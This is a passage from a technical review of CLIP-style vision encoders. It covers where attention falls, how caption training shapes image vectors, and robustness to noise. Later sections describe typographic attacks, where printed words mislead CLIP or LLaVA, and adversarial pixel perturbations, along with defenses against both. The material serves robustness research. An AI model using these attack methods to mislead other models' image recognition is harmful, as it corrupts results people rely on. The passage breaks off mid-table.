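where eₚ is a vector for the position of p, x_q is the content of q, and Q is the only matrix that training changes. The patches' contents serve as the values, and the image vector is the average of the layer's outputs. Each matched pair consists of two copies of one image, with different random patches hidden in each. Other images supply the mismatched pairs.

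Huang and colleagues proved that training brings the contrastive loss close to its lowest possible value. By then, every patch attends almost entirely to the largest area, wherever the patch lies. The share of attention on the other areas shrinks toward zero as the number of patches grows.

Learning starts from uniform attention, because Q is zero at first. Suppose an image has 100 patches, with a lawn covering 50 and five objects covering 10 each. The lawn begins with an attention share of 0.5 and each object with 0.1. Leaving aside the hidden patches and the varying strengths, the similarity of the two copies is the sum of the squared shares:

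S = 0.5² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.30.

If an area has share a, a small increase in its score changes S at a rate proportional to a(a − S). That gives 0.10 for the lawn and −0.02 for each object, so training raises the lawn's score first. The lawn's share then grows until it has nearly all the attention and the gradient approaches zero. A score advantage of ln 100, about 4.6, is enough to give it 99%. Attending to a single small object would also bring S to its maximum of 1, but training favors the lawn because it starts with a larger share.

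The largest area is not always background. If a dog covered half the image, the same calculation would favor the dog, and in Huang and colleagues' illustration the large feature is an animal's fur and the small one is the leaves behind it. The theorem therefore supports the size view more directly than it supports lazy aggregation. Lazy aggregation requires the lawn patches to have already absorbed information about the dog, but in a one-layer network they attract attention through their own content.

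#### The effect of the training task

Huang and colleagues also analyzed a nearly identical network that learns to fill in hidden patches. The visible pieces of a ball, for example, help the network reconstruct a hidden piece. They proved that each hidden patch in this network ends up attending to its own area, even if that area is small.

When the imbalance is large, a patch in a small area learns in two phases under reconstruction training. First its score for the largest area drops, then its score for its own area rises. Under contrastive training, the largest area leads from the start.

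The researchers compared this with real encoders of the same Base size, all trained on ImageNet. For each patch, they recorded the positions of the ten patches it attended to most in the last layer, then measured how much these positions differed between patches. The positions differed most in an encoder trained to reconstruct images, and less in a contrastive encoder, in DINO and in a label-trained encoder. Architecture alone evidently does not fix the attention pattern. The results for DINO and the label-trained encoder also show that similar attention across patches is not unique to contrastive training. But the measure doesn't show whether the patches all attended to the largest area, as the theorem predicts, or to a few high-norm tokens.

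SigLIP 2 may be a mixed case, since it also learns to reproduce the features of hidden patches in the last part of its training. The theory suggests this could make attention more varied, but Huang and colleagues did not test encoders trained on captions.

#### Why the theorem doesn't cover captions

In the theorem, both halves of a matched pair come from the same image, so every area is equally useful for matching them, and the network learns to attend to the largest area because it starts with the most attention. A caption can make one area more useful than the others. Suppose one of the five objects in the 100-patch image is a ball, and the caption's vector points along the ball's feature. The similarity is then the ball's attention share, 0.1. It rises at a rate of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 as the ball's score increases and falls at a rate of 0.05 as the lawn's score increases, so the same network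 would learn to attend to the ball.

Area still matters in this version. If the caption described the lawn instead, the lawn's rate would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, nearly three times the ball's. Captions would determine what the network learns to attend to, and area would affect how quickly it learns. This calculation covers only the first training step and assumes a fixed text vector and no mismatched captions. In CLIP, the text encoder trains alongside the image encoder, many layers mix the patches before pooling, and captions vary in what they mention. The theorem shows that contrastive training can produce a preference for large areas without any captions, but not that it does so in CLIP.

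### CLIP and DINO trained on the same images

Published CLIP and DINO models differ in both training method and data, and CLIP's training sets are far larger. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the difference in data by training both models from scratch on the same 10 million web images for 20 passes, using the same Base-size vision transformer. Only CLIP received the images' captions.

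The researchers then trained linear classifiers on each encoder's features. They also connected each encoder to a language model, following the design of the chatbot LLaVA-1.5, and tested the resulting systems on 20 sets of questions about images.

| Test | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flower species | 78.7% | 80.7% |
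| Questions about printed text | 47.5% | 40.0% |
| General questions | 46.2% | 46.0% |
| Reasoning questions | 41.2% | 41.5% |
| Questions about documents and charts | 33.2% | 33.1% |

Captions helped most with recognizing car models, bird species and printed words, and made almost no difference for ordinary objects. This fits the view that captions set the focus if web captions often repeat the words in an image or give a car's exact model, as a seller's caption would. Flower species are an exception, perhaps because captions name them less reliably. Liu and colleagues didn't count how often captions mentioned any of these things.

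To compare the image vectors directly, they looked for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one encoder and below 0.5 in the other. Pairs that were similar only in CLIP tended to share an object type or printed text, even when their styles differed, while pairs that were similar only in DINO tended to share colors or visual style. A linear classifier could identify ImageNet objects about equally well from either encoder, so captions seem to have changed how much objects count toward similarity more than whether the encoder could recognize them.

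Some of the contrast may come from the losses rather than the captions, however, because DINO's loss compares altered views of the same image and CLIP's compares images with texts. Within caption training, the choice of loss mattered little. Replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's lowered the average score on the question sets from 41.4% to 40.8%, and using a large pretrained language model as the text encoder gave 40.5%. Liu and colleagues point out that 10 million images is a small training set by current standards.

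Questions about printed text are the most informative about where an encoder focuses, because words are usually visible only in their own pixels. CLIP's advantage on these questions suggests that its features kept more information from the patches containing words. However, the study didn't measure which image regions influenced the vectors.

Comparing individual features supports the idea that captions affect what an encoder represents. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to break patch tokens from CLIP and DINOv2 into 24,576 possible features each. One CLIP feature responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responded to car accidents, plane crashes and even cartoon crashes.

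These images have little in common visually, but captions can connect them with a word such as "Brazil" or "crash." The DINOv2 feature closest to the Brazil feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly showed lamps. Because Stevens and colleagues analyzed patch tokens, the result suggests that captions influence the patches as well as the pooled vector. This result is weaker evidence about the cause than the controlled comparison, since the two pretrained encoders learned from different images. The researchers also identified the features by inspecting examples, so they could have missed a DINOv2 equivalent spread over several features.

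### Captions without their opening summary

Two 2026 studies changed the text used in training. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* examined long captions, which usually open with a one-sentence summary of the image and then add details. An encoder can often match such a caption to its image from the opening sentence alone, so training puts little pressure on it to learn from the rest.

Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on long captions, depended heavily on a caption's first sentence. One test measured how often it ranked the right image first for captions from DOCCI, a set of photographs with detailed descriptions. Swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered accuracy by 9.7 points, and deleting the first sentence lowered it by 17.1. Deletion also removes information, so the swap is better evidence of a bias toward early text.

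Their alternative, DeBias-CLIP, trains on two captions per image. One is the full description. The other omits the opening summary and contains a random selection of the remaining sentences, preceded by empty tokens so that the text encoder also trains on later positions. Long-CLIP's second caption is the summary alone.

Most of the improvement came from using everything except the summary as the second caption. This raised accuracy from 75.2% to 80.9% on DOCCI and from 82.7% to 92.6% on Urban1k, a set of street scenes with long captions. Sampling sentences and adding empty tokens mainly helped with short captions. With the complete method, swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered DOCCI accuracy by 3.5 points instead of 9.7.

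The researchers also tested whether a different text encoder design would remove the bias. TULIP, another long-caption model, represents the distances between words instead of their absolute positions. In the Large models, the swap lowered accuracy by 8.7 points for Long-CLIP, 7.3 for TULIP and 2.0 for DeBias-CLIP. Averaging all the text tokens didn't help either. The Base version of Long-CLIP lost 11.0 points with averaging and 10.4 without it. New captions therefore reduced the bias more than either change of architecture, though TULIP's training also differs from DeBias-CLIP's in other ways.

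These results concern the text encoder. Reordering a caption doesn't change the image vectors, so the text encoder must cause the whole drop, and the paper's attention plots cover words rather than image patches. Training on fuller captions could also lead the image encoder to keep smaller details. Researchers could test this by covering objects that only the captions' later sentences mention and comparing the effect on the image vector before and after the new training.

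### Captions split into noun phrases

Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues came closer to testing image regions in *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026). They argue that an encoder can match a long caption to the right image by its individual words, without learning which adjective belongs to which noun. A short phrase such as "a red couch" is harder to match this way, because many images contain a couch and something red.

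Their method, C²LIP, fine-tunes SigLIP with two additional losses. One matches the ordinary image vector with each noun phrase in the caption separately. The other changes the pooling during training. SigLIP normally uses the same learned probe for every image, but this loss uses the phrase's own vector c to gather information from the patches:

v(c) = a₁v₁ + … + a_N v_N.

Here v₁ to v_N are the patch tokens, projected into the space shared with text, and the weights a₁ to a_N are larger for patches whose tokens are more similar to c. Training makes v(c) similar to c. After training, the encoder uses its ordinary probe again.

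SugarCrepe tests whether an encoder ranks a correct caption above one with a small error, such as a swapped adjective. SigLIP scored 81.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same images and captions. Adding the loss for noun phrases raised this to 85.3%, and adding the phrase-guided pooling raised it to 85.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from changing the text paired with each image while keeping the architecture and ordinary pooling the same. The pooling loss had a hundredth of the phrase loss's weight, but giving it more weight did not raise the score.

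#### Did attention move to the named object?

Pham and colleagues show two photographs in which attention changed after training. For the phrase "black sweater," a sign in the background received less attention, while most patches on the sweater received the same amount or more. For "green tablecloth," the background, the cups and the beer cans lost attention, but the tablecloth didn't. An annotator might well label the cups and cans as foreground, so the second case suggests that attention follows the phrase and not just whatever looks like an object.

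Two photographs are little evidence, and these maps depend on the phrase. SigLIP's probe weights the patches the same way whatever the text, so the maps apparently show which patches match the phrase, not which patches form the image vector. The maps could improve even if the vector still drew on the same patches.

The text encoder improved too. SugarCrepe++ includes a test without images, in which two correct captions must be more similar to each other than to a wrong one. When the wrong caption was made by replacing a word, accuracy rose from 67.9% to 75.3% on this test and from 73.5% to 79.7% on the corresponding test with images. The gains with images could therefore come largely from better text vectors.

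Connecting the image encoder to a language model removes the original text encoder from the test. In this setup, C²LIP scored 69.7% on SugarCrepe++ and the original SigLIP scored 68.1%. The gain was much larger when the image and text encoders were tested together, from 63.5% to 69.9%. The image encoder seems to have improved somewhat, but the language model already did well with SigLIP's patch tokens, which left less room for improvement.

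C²LIP also lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet to 73.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data gave 75.9%, so the narrower training data can't explain this loss. Pham and colleagues attribute it to a vector that covers more of the scene, since ignoring everything except the main object helps on ImageNet. If they are right, the change in captions spread the encoder's focus over more of the image, but they didn't check this by masking regions. Accuracy at identifying aircraft models also fell, from 44.4% to 32.8%, so the encoder may have lost fine detail too.

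### Which predictions survive

The caption view's prediction about content has the best support. When Schrodi and colleagues changed which property the captions of digit images always named, the image vectors changed accordingly, even though the network and images stayed the same. The comparison of CLIP and DINO suggests the same for natural images, but it is less well controlled. The prediction about regions has much less support, because the 2026 caption studies mainly tested retrieval and choosing between captions.

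Captions can't be the general cause of background-heavy similarity, since Shi and colleagues also found it in transformers trained without captions and reduced it by limiting attention or changing the pooling. Captions may still add to the effect. The caption-trained ResNet scored at least 14 points lower on Point-in-Box than the other two ResNets, though it was also trained on different images.

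These findings can all be true of the same encoder. CLIP may keep information about a dog in the image vector because captions mention dogs, while attention lets image patches showing lawn hold some of that information in the middle layers. Captions would then explain what the encoder keeps, while where it stores that information would depend on the architecture.

The effect of size is harder to attribute to captions or architecture alone. Huang and colleagues prove that a region's area can attract attention when nothing else favors that region. But captions also tend to mention large objects early, and none of the caption studies varied the size of the named object.

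Varying captions and pooling independently would help separate their effects. Researchers could train encoders on images that each contain one large and one small object, using captions that name only the large object or only the small one, and train each version with attention pooling and again with max pooling. If captions determine what the image vector contains, covering the named object should change the vector most under both kinds of pooling. If architecture determines where the encoder stores that information, the similarity maps should change with the pooling, whichever object the captions name. If size has its own effect, encoders should recognize named small objects less accurately than named large ones, even after accounting for the detail lost at small sizes.

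## Noise and added text: how focus affects robustness to visible changes

If an image vector depends mainly on the object, noise in the background should rarely change the predicted label, while noise on the object should change it often. Two studies from 2022 tested this by adding noise to one part of an image at a time. On average, noise on the object did more damage, but the encoders that depended most on the object were not the most robust to noise elsewhere. Printed words complicate the distinction between object and background because captions often repeat them, so even a word on a background sign can be part of what the caption describes.

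### Noise in the foreground or the background

*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) introduced RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes such as dog, ship and truck. Paid workers outlined the object in each photograph. The researchers kept each encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on its features. They then added random noise at seven strengths to either the foreground or the background of about 5,000 test images.

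Some encoders tolerate noise anywhere better than others, so the researchers did not compare raw losses. Let a_bg be the accuracy with noise in the background, a_fg the accuracy with noise in the foreground, and ā the average of the two. The relative foreground sensitivity is

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / [2 · min(ā, 1 − ā)].

The denominator is the largest gap that two accuracies with that average could have. Suppose an encoder scores 90% with background noise and 70% with foreground noise. The average is 80%, so the gap could have been at most 40 points (100% against 60%), and the RFS is 20/40 = 0.5. Scores of 50% and 30% are also 20 points apart, but the largest possible gap is 80 points, so the RFS is only 0.25. A negative value means background noise lowers accuracy more than foreground noise does.

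CLIP's transformers and ResNets both had a lower RFS than label-trained networks of the same type. So did SimCLR, a ResNet trained without captions by contrasting altered views of images, so captions can't be the only reason for a low RFS. Larger patches also lowered RFS among label-trained transformers.

As the noise got stronger, the transformers' RFS rose while the ResNets' hardly changed. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers shift attention away from badly corrupted regions, but they did not measure attention. The effect of noise also depended heavily on the class. For many ships and birds, background noise did more harm than noise on the object, and Grad-CAM maps of some of these images highlighted water or branches. However, the average overlap between the maps and the objects was similar across models with widely different RFS, so the maps did not reliably indicate noise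 sensitivity.

Adding equal noise to every pixel puts more total noise into the larger region, so the researchers repeated the test with equal total noise in each region. They found nearly the same trends.

### Zero-shot CLIP on Salient ImageNet

The RIVAL10 test used trained linear classifiers, whereas Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) tested CLIP's zero-shot predictions in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*. They took the features that a ResNet-50 relied on most for each ImageNet class and asked workers whether each feature was part of the object. An image's core region was the area showing features that workers judged to be part of the object. They then added noise of a fixed strength either to the core region or to everything else, in about 226,000 images.

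| Encoder | No noise | Noise outside the core | Noise on the core | Relative core sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Base, 16-pixel patches | 76.6% | 69.3% | 58.9% | 0.14 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 68.7% | 55.9% | 31.2% | 0.28 |
| Label-trained transformer, Base, 16-pixel patches | 88.7% | 83.5% | 71.5% | 0.27 |
| DeiT, Base (label-trained with heavy image alteration) | 95.8% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 0.22 |
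| Label-trained ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 |

The last column uses the RFS formula with the core region in place of the foreground. For CLIP's Base model, the two noisy accuracies average 64.1%, so the value is 0.104/(2 × 0.359) = 0.145. Singla and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP transformers are highly susceptible to incidental features.

The formula exaggerates CLIP's difference from the other models because it assumes that accuracy could have reached 100%, while CLIP scored only 76.6% without noise. Dividing the difference between the accuracy losses from noise on the core and noise elsewhere by their sum avoids this assumption. This gives 0.42 for CLIP and 0.54 for the label-trained transformer of the same size, so CLIP still depends less on the core, but the gap is smaller. The two models lost about the same number of percentage points from noise on the core, and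 CLIP lost two more from noise elsewhere.

The core regions may also favor ResNets, since they come from features that a ResNet used. But this can't fully explain CLIP's low values, because RIVAL10 used outlines drawn by people and gave a similar result.

The table gives little support to the idea that focusing on the object protects an encoder from changes elsewhere. The label-trained ResNet-50 has the highest relative core sensitivity, yet it lost 7.8 points from noise outside the core, while DeiT lost 1.1. CLIP's ResNet-50 also scores higher on this measure than CLIP's transformer, and it lost more in both tests. A network's general tolerance for noise seems to matter more than its focus on the object.

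An experiment with ResNet-50 networks trained on labels points to the same conclusion. Singla and colleagues penalized the networks when small changes outside the core affected the loss. The penalty alone raised accuracy with noise in those areas only from 52.0% to 54.4%, about as much as accuracy varied between training runs. Adding noise outside the core during training raised it to 59.2%, and combining the noise with the penalty raised it to 63.9%. But training on noise also teaches a network to tolerate noise, so most of the gain may come from that tolerance rather than a change of focus.

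A drop in accuracy from background noise also may not mean that the encoder was using the background as evidence. In a transformer, attention can mix content from noisy background tokens into the object's tokens, and accuracy would then fall even if the original background had contributed nothing.

#### The largest losses

Adding noise to an incidental feature sharply reduced CLIP's accuracy on some classes. In a Base model with 32-pixel patches, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 12.3% for mountain tents and from 67.7% to zero for three-toed sloths, but only from 72.3% to 69.2% for police vans.

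These figures are from selected cases, each based on the 65 images in a class that most strongly showed one incidental feature, and the paper lists only some of those features. Across the whole test set, the same model lost 7.7 points when noise was added outside the core. The areas marked as incidental can also overlap with the object, so some of the noise may have fallen on the sloth as well as its surroundings.

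Whether a region is incidental depends on the label. Workers judged the same mountain feature to be incidental for "alpine ibex" and "ski" but part of the object for "valley" and "volcano." An encoder that ignored mountains would be less affected by noise behind an ibex, but it would be useless for recognizing valleys.

### Noise over the whole image

The two region-by-region studies predate SigLIP and SigLIP 2. More recent studies of CLIP-type encoders mostly corrupt the whole image, and focusing on the object doesn't obviously protect an encoder when the noise covers the object too.

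Training data seems to make a large difference to robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four Large encoders with 14-pixel patches on images with moderately strong corruption. The error rate was 25.8% for MetaCLIP trained on 400 million pairs, 22.0% for MetaCLIP trained on a much larger set, 19.3% for an encoder trained on Apple's filtered DFN data, and 13.2% for EVA02. The paper credits careful data selection more than quantity, although EVA02's network also differs from the others.

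*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarizes two other studies. Tu and colleagues tested 84 CLIP models and found that sensitivity to blur depends strongly on the encoder's architecture. Bao and colleagues found that as corruption gets worse, CLIP's image vectors bunch together, even across classes, which makes the classes harder to tell apart whichever region the encoder favors.

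#### From texture to shape during training

In *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) followed an OpenCLIP Base model from random initialization through 65 training epochs. At each stage, they showed it images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and recorded whether it chose the shape label or the texture label. They also measured what fraction of its accuracy it lost when they added noise to small photographs from the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100.

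Early in training, the model strongly preferred texture and was most sensitive to noise. Both the preference and the sensitivity then declined, with a correlation of 0.62. This link would make sense if noise hides fine texture but leaves outlines visible. But many things change as a network trains, and any two curves that both decline will tend to correlate, so a single training run can't show that relying more on shape made the model less sensitive to noise.

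A third measure followed the same pattern. The researchers checked whether the similarity between the vectors of original and distorted images matched people's ratings of image quality. The match was best early on and then got worse. Information imbalance may explain this, but the study did not test that explanation. Captions rarely mention noise or blur, so training may lead the encoder to discard them.

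Relying more on shape and less on texture could improve an encoder's robustness to noise without moving its focus to a different region, because objects and backgrounds both have texture and shape. In a photo of a dog in front of a skyline, for example, the dog's fur is texture in the foreground and the skyline is shape in the background.

### Why printed words draw focus

In a typographic attack, a small label added to an image can make a model misidentify a large object. In an example from *Less is More* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), CLIP recognized a duck correctly until the researchers added the word "goose" to the picture.

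Reading text in images helps CLIP match them to their training captions, because the captions often repeat that text. For example, when a book cover's caption is the book's title, an encoder can match the two by reading the cover. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software on LAION-2B and found text in 54.6% of its images. About 15% of caption words appeared exactly in the paired image, and about 30% did when they allowed for small spelling differences.

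To measure how much CLIP relies on these words, the researchers painted over them and compared each image with its original caption. As a control, they painted over similarly shaped areas, using the outlines of text in other images.

| Change to images containing text | Average similarity to the caption |
|---|---|
| None | 0.336 |
| All text painted over | 0.297 |
| Control areas painted over | 0.326 |
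| Only words repeated in the caption painted over | 0.299 |
| Control areas painted over | 0.334 |

Removing the words the caption repeated lowered the similarity by 0.037, compared with 0.002 for the control. This is a good masking test because the control accounts for most of the damage done by the painting itself. Lin and colleagues also found that larger words did not generally raise the similarity and that small ones could dominate the score. For printed words, being repeated in the caption seems to matter more than covering many patches.

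Filtering training data with CLIP may reinforce the effect. LAION-2B contains only image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored above a similarity threshold, and images whose words match their captions tend to score well. In CC12M, which was compiled without CLIP, 37% of images contained text and only 6% of caption words appeared exactly in the image.

### Training without the words

Cao and colleagues tested the cause by changing the training images. They began with 1.1 billion image-text pairs, about 40% of which had text in the image. They trained four Base models for the same number of steps: one on the original set, one on the set with the text in the images blurred, one on the set without the images that contained text, and one on a random sample the same size as this filtered set. To test the models, they added the name of an easily confused class at a random position in each ImageNet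 photograph.

| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet with misleading words |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| Random 0.7 billion | 68.2% | 35.7% |
| All 1.1 billion, text blurred | 68.3% | 45.8% |
| 0.7 billion without text | 70.8% | 68.8% |

Filtering almost eliminated the weakness to misleading words and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary images. The comparison with the random sample rules out training-set size as the reason. For a Large model, filtering raised accuracy on images with misleading words from 41.5% to 74.6%, but the improvement on ordinary images shrank to 0.3 points.

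Blurring helped much less, perhaps because text detectors miss some words. If a detector finds the title on a poster but misses the small print, filtering removes the whole image, while blurring leaves the small print readable. The captions also still contain the blurred words, which may be another reason. Cao and colleagues did not test either explanation.

Filtering removes both the printed words and the captions that repeat them. Lin and colleagues separated the two by training small models on three million pairs that all had text in the image. When the captions shared no words with the image, a transformer reached 13.2% on ImageNet, about the same as with three million random pairs (13.1%). When the captions only repeated words from the image, it reached 1.3%. So the repetition, rather than the presence of text, stops the encoder from learning about objects. However, captions that only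 repeat words from the image also tend to be short, and some of the loss may come from how little information they contain.

### How words reach the image vector

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of CLIP that carry information about printed words. They put a wrong class name on each image and trained linear classifiers to predict either the object or the word from the summary token at every layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the first half of the network and then rose sharply. At the last layer, a classifier could identify the word more than 99% of the time.

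To find the attention heads responsible, they printed words along the bottom of 10,000 photographs. For each head, they measured how much of the summary token's attention to patches went to that strip. A few heads in the second half of the network scored far above the rest. A head that favored the bottom of every image would also score high, so a high score by itself is weak evidence that a head responds to text.

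The researchers then ran a causal test by going down the ranking and switching off each head's contribution to the summary token. They kept a head switched off if this improved accuracy on images with misleading words at random positions and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than one point. Switching off at most 10.1% of the heads improved accuracy with misleading words by up to 22% on a 100-class version of ImageNet. A small share of the heads therefore passes much of the information about words to the image vector, and the encoder recognizes objects almost as well without them.

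Hufe and colleagues also adjusted these heads without switching them off. They set the summary token's attention to itself to a chosen value α and scaled its attention to the patches so that the total stayed at 1. Raising α weakened the effect of misleading words. Chew and colleagues instead set this self-attention to zero in the last layer, which improved recognition of off-center objects. Making the summary token rely more on the patches can thus improve recognition of neglected objects, but in some heads it also strengthens the effect of misleading words.

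Two 2026 papers develop this approach. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* defines the task as finding the smallest set of components that carry information about the word, while preserving accuracy on ordinary images. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* criticizes ranking heads by attention weights, which it describes as noisier in deeper networks, and instead identifies them by their causal effect.

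### Misleading words in newer encoders

SCAM is a set of photographs of objects with misleading handwritten words, plus versions with the words added digitally. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), accuracy fell by an average of 26% across the 99 models in its evaluation. The results below come from the paper *SCAM* (2025). All the CLIP models are the Large size with 14-pixel patches, and three of them were trained on CommonPool, a collection of web images and captions.

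| Encoder and training data | No word | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, Large | 99.6% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| CLIP, CommonPool, unfiltered | 99.5% | 74.7% | 68.6% |
| CLIP, CommonPool, LAION's filter | 99.4% | 74.9% | 59.1% |
| CLIP, CommonPool, filtered by CLIP similarity | 99.5% | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 99.1% | 62.5% | 48.2% |

The four CLIP models share a design, so the differences among them must come largely from the data. The low scores after filtering by CLIP similarity are consistent with the concern that such filters favor images containing text that matches their captions. But LAION's filter also uses CLIP similarity, and it reduced accuracy only with digital words. SigLIP did better than every CLIP model in the table, but its loss, pooling and training data all differ from CLIP's, so the comparison doesn't show why.

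*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to SigLIP 2. Among 22 models, the SigLIP 2 encoders were the most robust overall to misleading words, unusually difficult photographs and generated images designed to confuse a classifier. CLIP's heat maps shifted from the object to the added word. SigLIP 2's maps shifted less when the object was easy to recognize, but still highlighted words when it was not. Masking certain single attention heads changed CLIP's accuracy by more than 15%, while SigLIP 2 showed no such dependence on particular heads.

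The maps are less conclusive than the accuracy results. A map for the wrong label "goose" should highlight the word "goose," so if SigLIP 2 chose the wrong label less often, maps of its predictions would also highlight words less often. Comparing maps for the correct label in both encoders would be fairer.

Chatbots that use CLIP can have the same problem even when the added words are not misleading. In *Cure or Poison?*, Wang, Wang and Cai (2025) added a white strip below each photograph and either left it blank or printed the user's question in it. With a blank strip, LLaVA-1.5, which uses a Large CLIP encoder, correctly answered 84% of questions about which objects were present. Its accuracy fell to 64% when the question was printed in the strip as well as typed. Qwen2.5-VL, which uses a different encoder, improved from 80.5% to 83.0%.

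The researchers blame CLIP's excessive attention to the strip. But their measurement, from 35 images, shows only that patches in the strip attended strongly to themselves, not that other tokens attended to them. The two chatbots also have different language models, so the encoder may not explain the whole difference.

### When focus on described content helps

Focusing on the described region should help when noise falls elsewhere in the image, but the Salient ImageNet comparison suggests that this advantage is small compared with general noise tolerance. The same focus hurts when noise falls on the described region. CLIP's Base model lost more than twice as many points from noise on the core region as from noise outside it.

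Printed words can help or harm an encoder even when its focus doesn't change. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, another image-text model, on three million pairs with text in every image, in none, or in a random mixture. They tested how often it ranked the right image first for a caption. On photographs whose captions require reading, it scored 70.1% after training only on images with text, 56.3% after training on the mixture and 31.8% after training on images without text. On ordinary COCO photographs, it scored 42.9% after training only on images with text, 48.9% with the mixture and 50.0% without text.

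An encoder that ignores words is safer when anyone can put a misleading label on an object, but it is worse at finding a book by its title. Cao and colleagues recommend leaving words to a separate text-recognition system. With Hufe and colleagues' method, a user can instead switch off the attention heads that read text for one task and leave them on for another.

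## Adversarial perturbations: whether stable focus protects the encoder

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixels, usually too small for people to notice, computed to make a particular model fail. Unlike random noise, it exploits the changes the model is most sensitive to. Researchers limit how much each color value may change. A limit of 4/255 allows at most four steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

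Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the percentage it still classifies correctly after the perturbation. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, because a stronger attack might succeed where a weaker one failed. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, tested a base CLIP model on 16 datasets with perturbations limited to 1/255. Its average accuracy fell from 64.4% to 4.9% under a standard attack called PGD, and to 0.09% under AutoAttack, a more demanding set of attacks.

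Stability alone doesn't make an answer correct. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) added weak random noise to images and measured how far CLIP's image vectors moved. Adversarial images fooled the model, yet their vectors moved less than those of ordinary images, which they call "false stability." Only stronger noise moved the adversarial images' vectors disproportionately far. Stable focus would protect an encoder only if it stayed on the right evidence.

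### Training CLIP to keep its original map

Yu and colleagues compared maps of the same photographs before and after an attack. In their examples, the bright area moved from an animal's head to another object or the background, or disappeared. They call these maps text-guided attention, but the maps show similarity, computed using dot products with the text vector for the correct class.

They then fine-tuned CLIP to keep the original maps. Let x be an image, x′ its adversarial version, A_old the map from the original CLIP and A_new the map from the model in training. The two additional loss terms are

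L₁ = average of ‖A_new(x′) − A_old(x)‖,
L₂ = average of ‖A_new(x) − A_old(x)‖.

The first term, L₁, pulls the map of the adversarial image toward the original map of the clean image. The second, L₂, keeps the new model's map of the clean image close to the original one, to preserve accuracy on clean images. The full loss is the ordinary classification loss on adversarial images plus 0.08·L₁ + 0.05·L₂.

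After fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the model averaged 42.09% robust accuracy over the 16 datasets. The best earlier method, PMG-AFT, reached 32.51%, 9.58 points lower. PMG-AFT also trains on adversarial images and keeps the model's features close to those of the original CLIP. Clean accuracy was 56.4% with the new method and 46.6% with PMG-AFT. Tiny-ImageNet is one of the 16 datasets, but robust accuracy rose on nearly all the others too.

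Against CW, another standard attack, the gain was almost as large (40.50% compared with 31.07%). On three other sets of unusual or difficult images, it was 5.45 points. It was much smaller in the tests in the last three rows of the table.

| Test | Text-guided training | PMG-AFT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit of 1/255 | 42.09% | 32.51% |
| AutoAttack, limit of 1/255 | 30.86% | 30.78% |
| PGD, average over limits of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 | 20.45% | 19.27% |
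| PGD, after fine-tuning on 100 ImageNet classes instead | 24.74% | 23.93% |

If the averages in the third row include the results in the first, PMG-AFT must have been about three points better at the two larger limits. The AutoAttack result is also hard to compare with the main one, because Yu and colleagues reduced the weight of L₂ from 0.05 to 0.009 for that experiment. They acknowledge that the improvement under AutoAttack is limited.

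The method was also sensitive to small changes in the weights. Raising the weight of L₁ from 0.08 to 0.09 lowered average robust accuracy from 42.0% to 32.3%. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) later compared methods on Flickr30k photographs, using a Base model with 16-pixel patches. After an attack, a correct caption ranked first for 49.3% of images with text-guided training, 54.7% with PMG-AFT, and 52.5% with FARE, which needs no labels and keeps the image vector close to the original one.

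### Whether the shift causes the error

The maps appear to come from the final patch tokens, which CLIP discards, so a change in those tokens can't itself cause a wrong label. The perturbation must disturb something earlier in the network, which could then change both the map and the image vector. The shift in the map could still reflect a harmful change in earlier attention, but the final map doesn't establish that.

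The map uses the correct class name, so we would also expect it to change whenever an attack makes the image match that name less well. Li and colleagues found similar shifts in ordinary photographs that CLIP or its prompt-tuned version misclassified, so the shift is not specific to attacks.

The ablations, in which Yu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of their method, are more informative.

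| Training loss | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss on adversarial images | 29.5% | 45.0% |
| With L₁ added | 31.7% | 50.0% |
| With L₁ and L₂ added | 42.0% | 56.5% |
| Both terms, using Grad-CAM maps | 29.5% | 45.0% |
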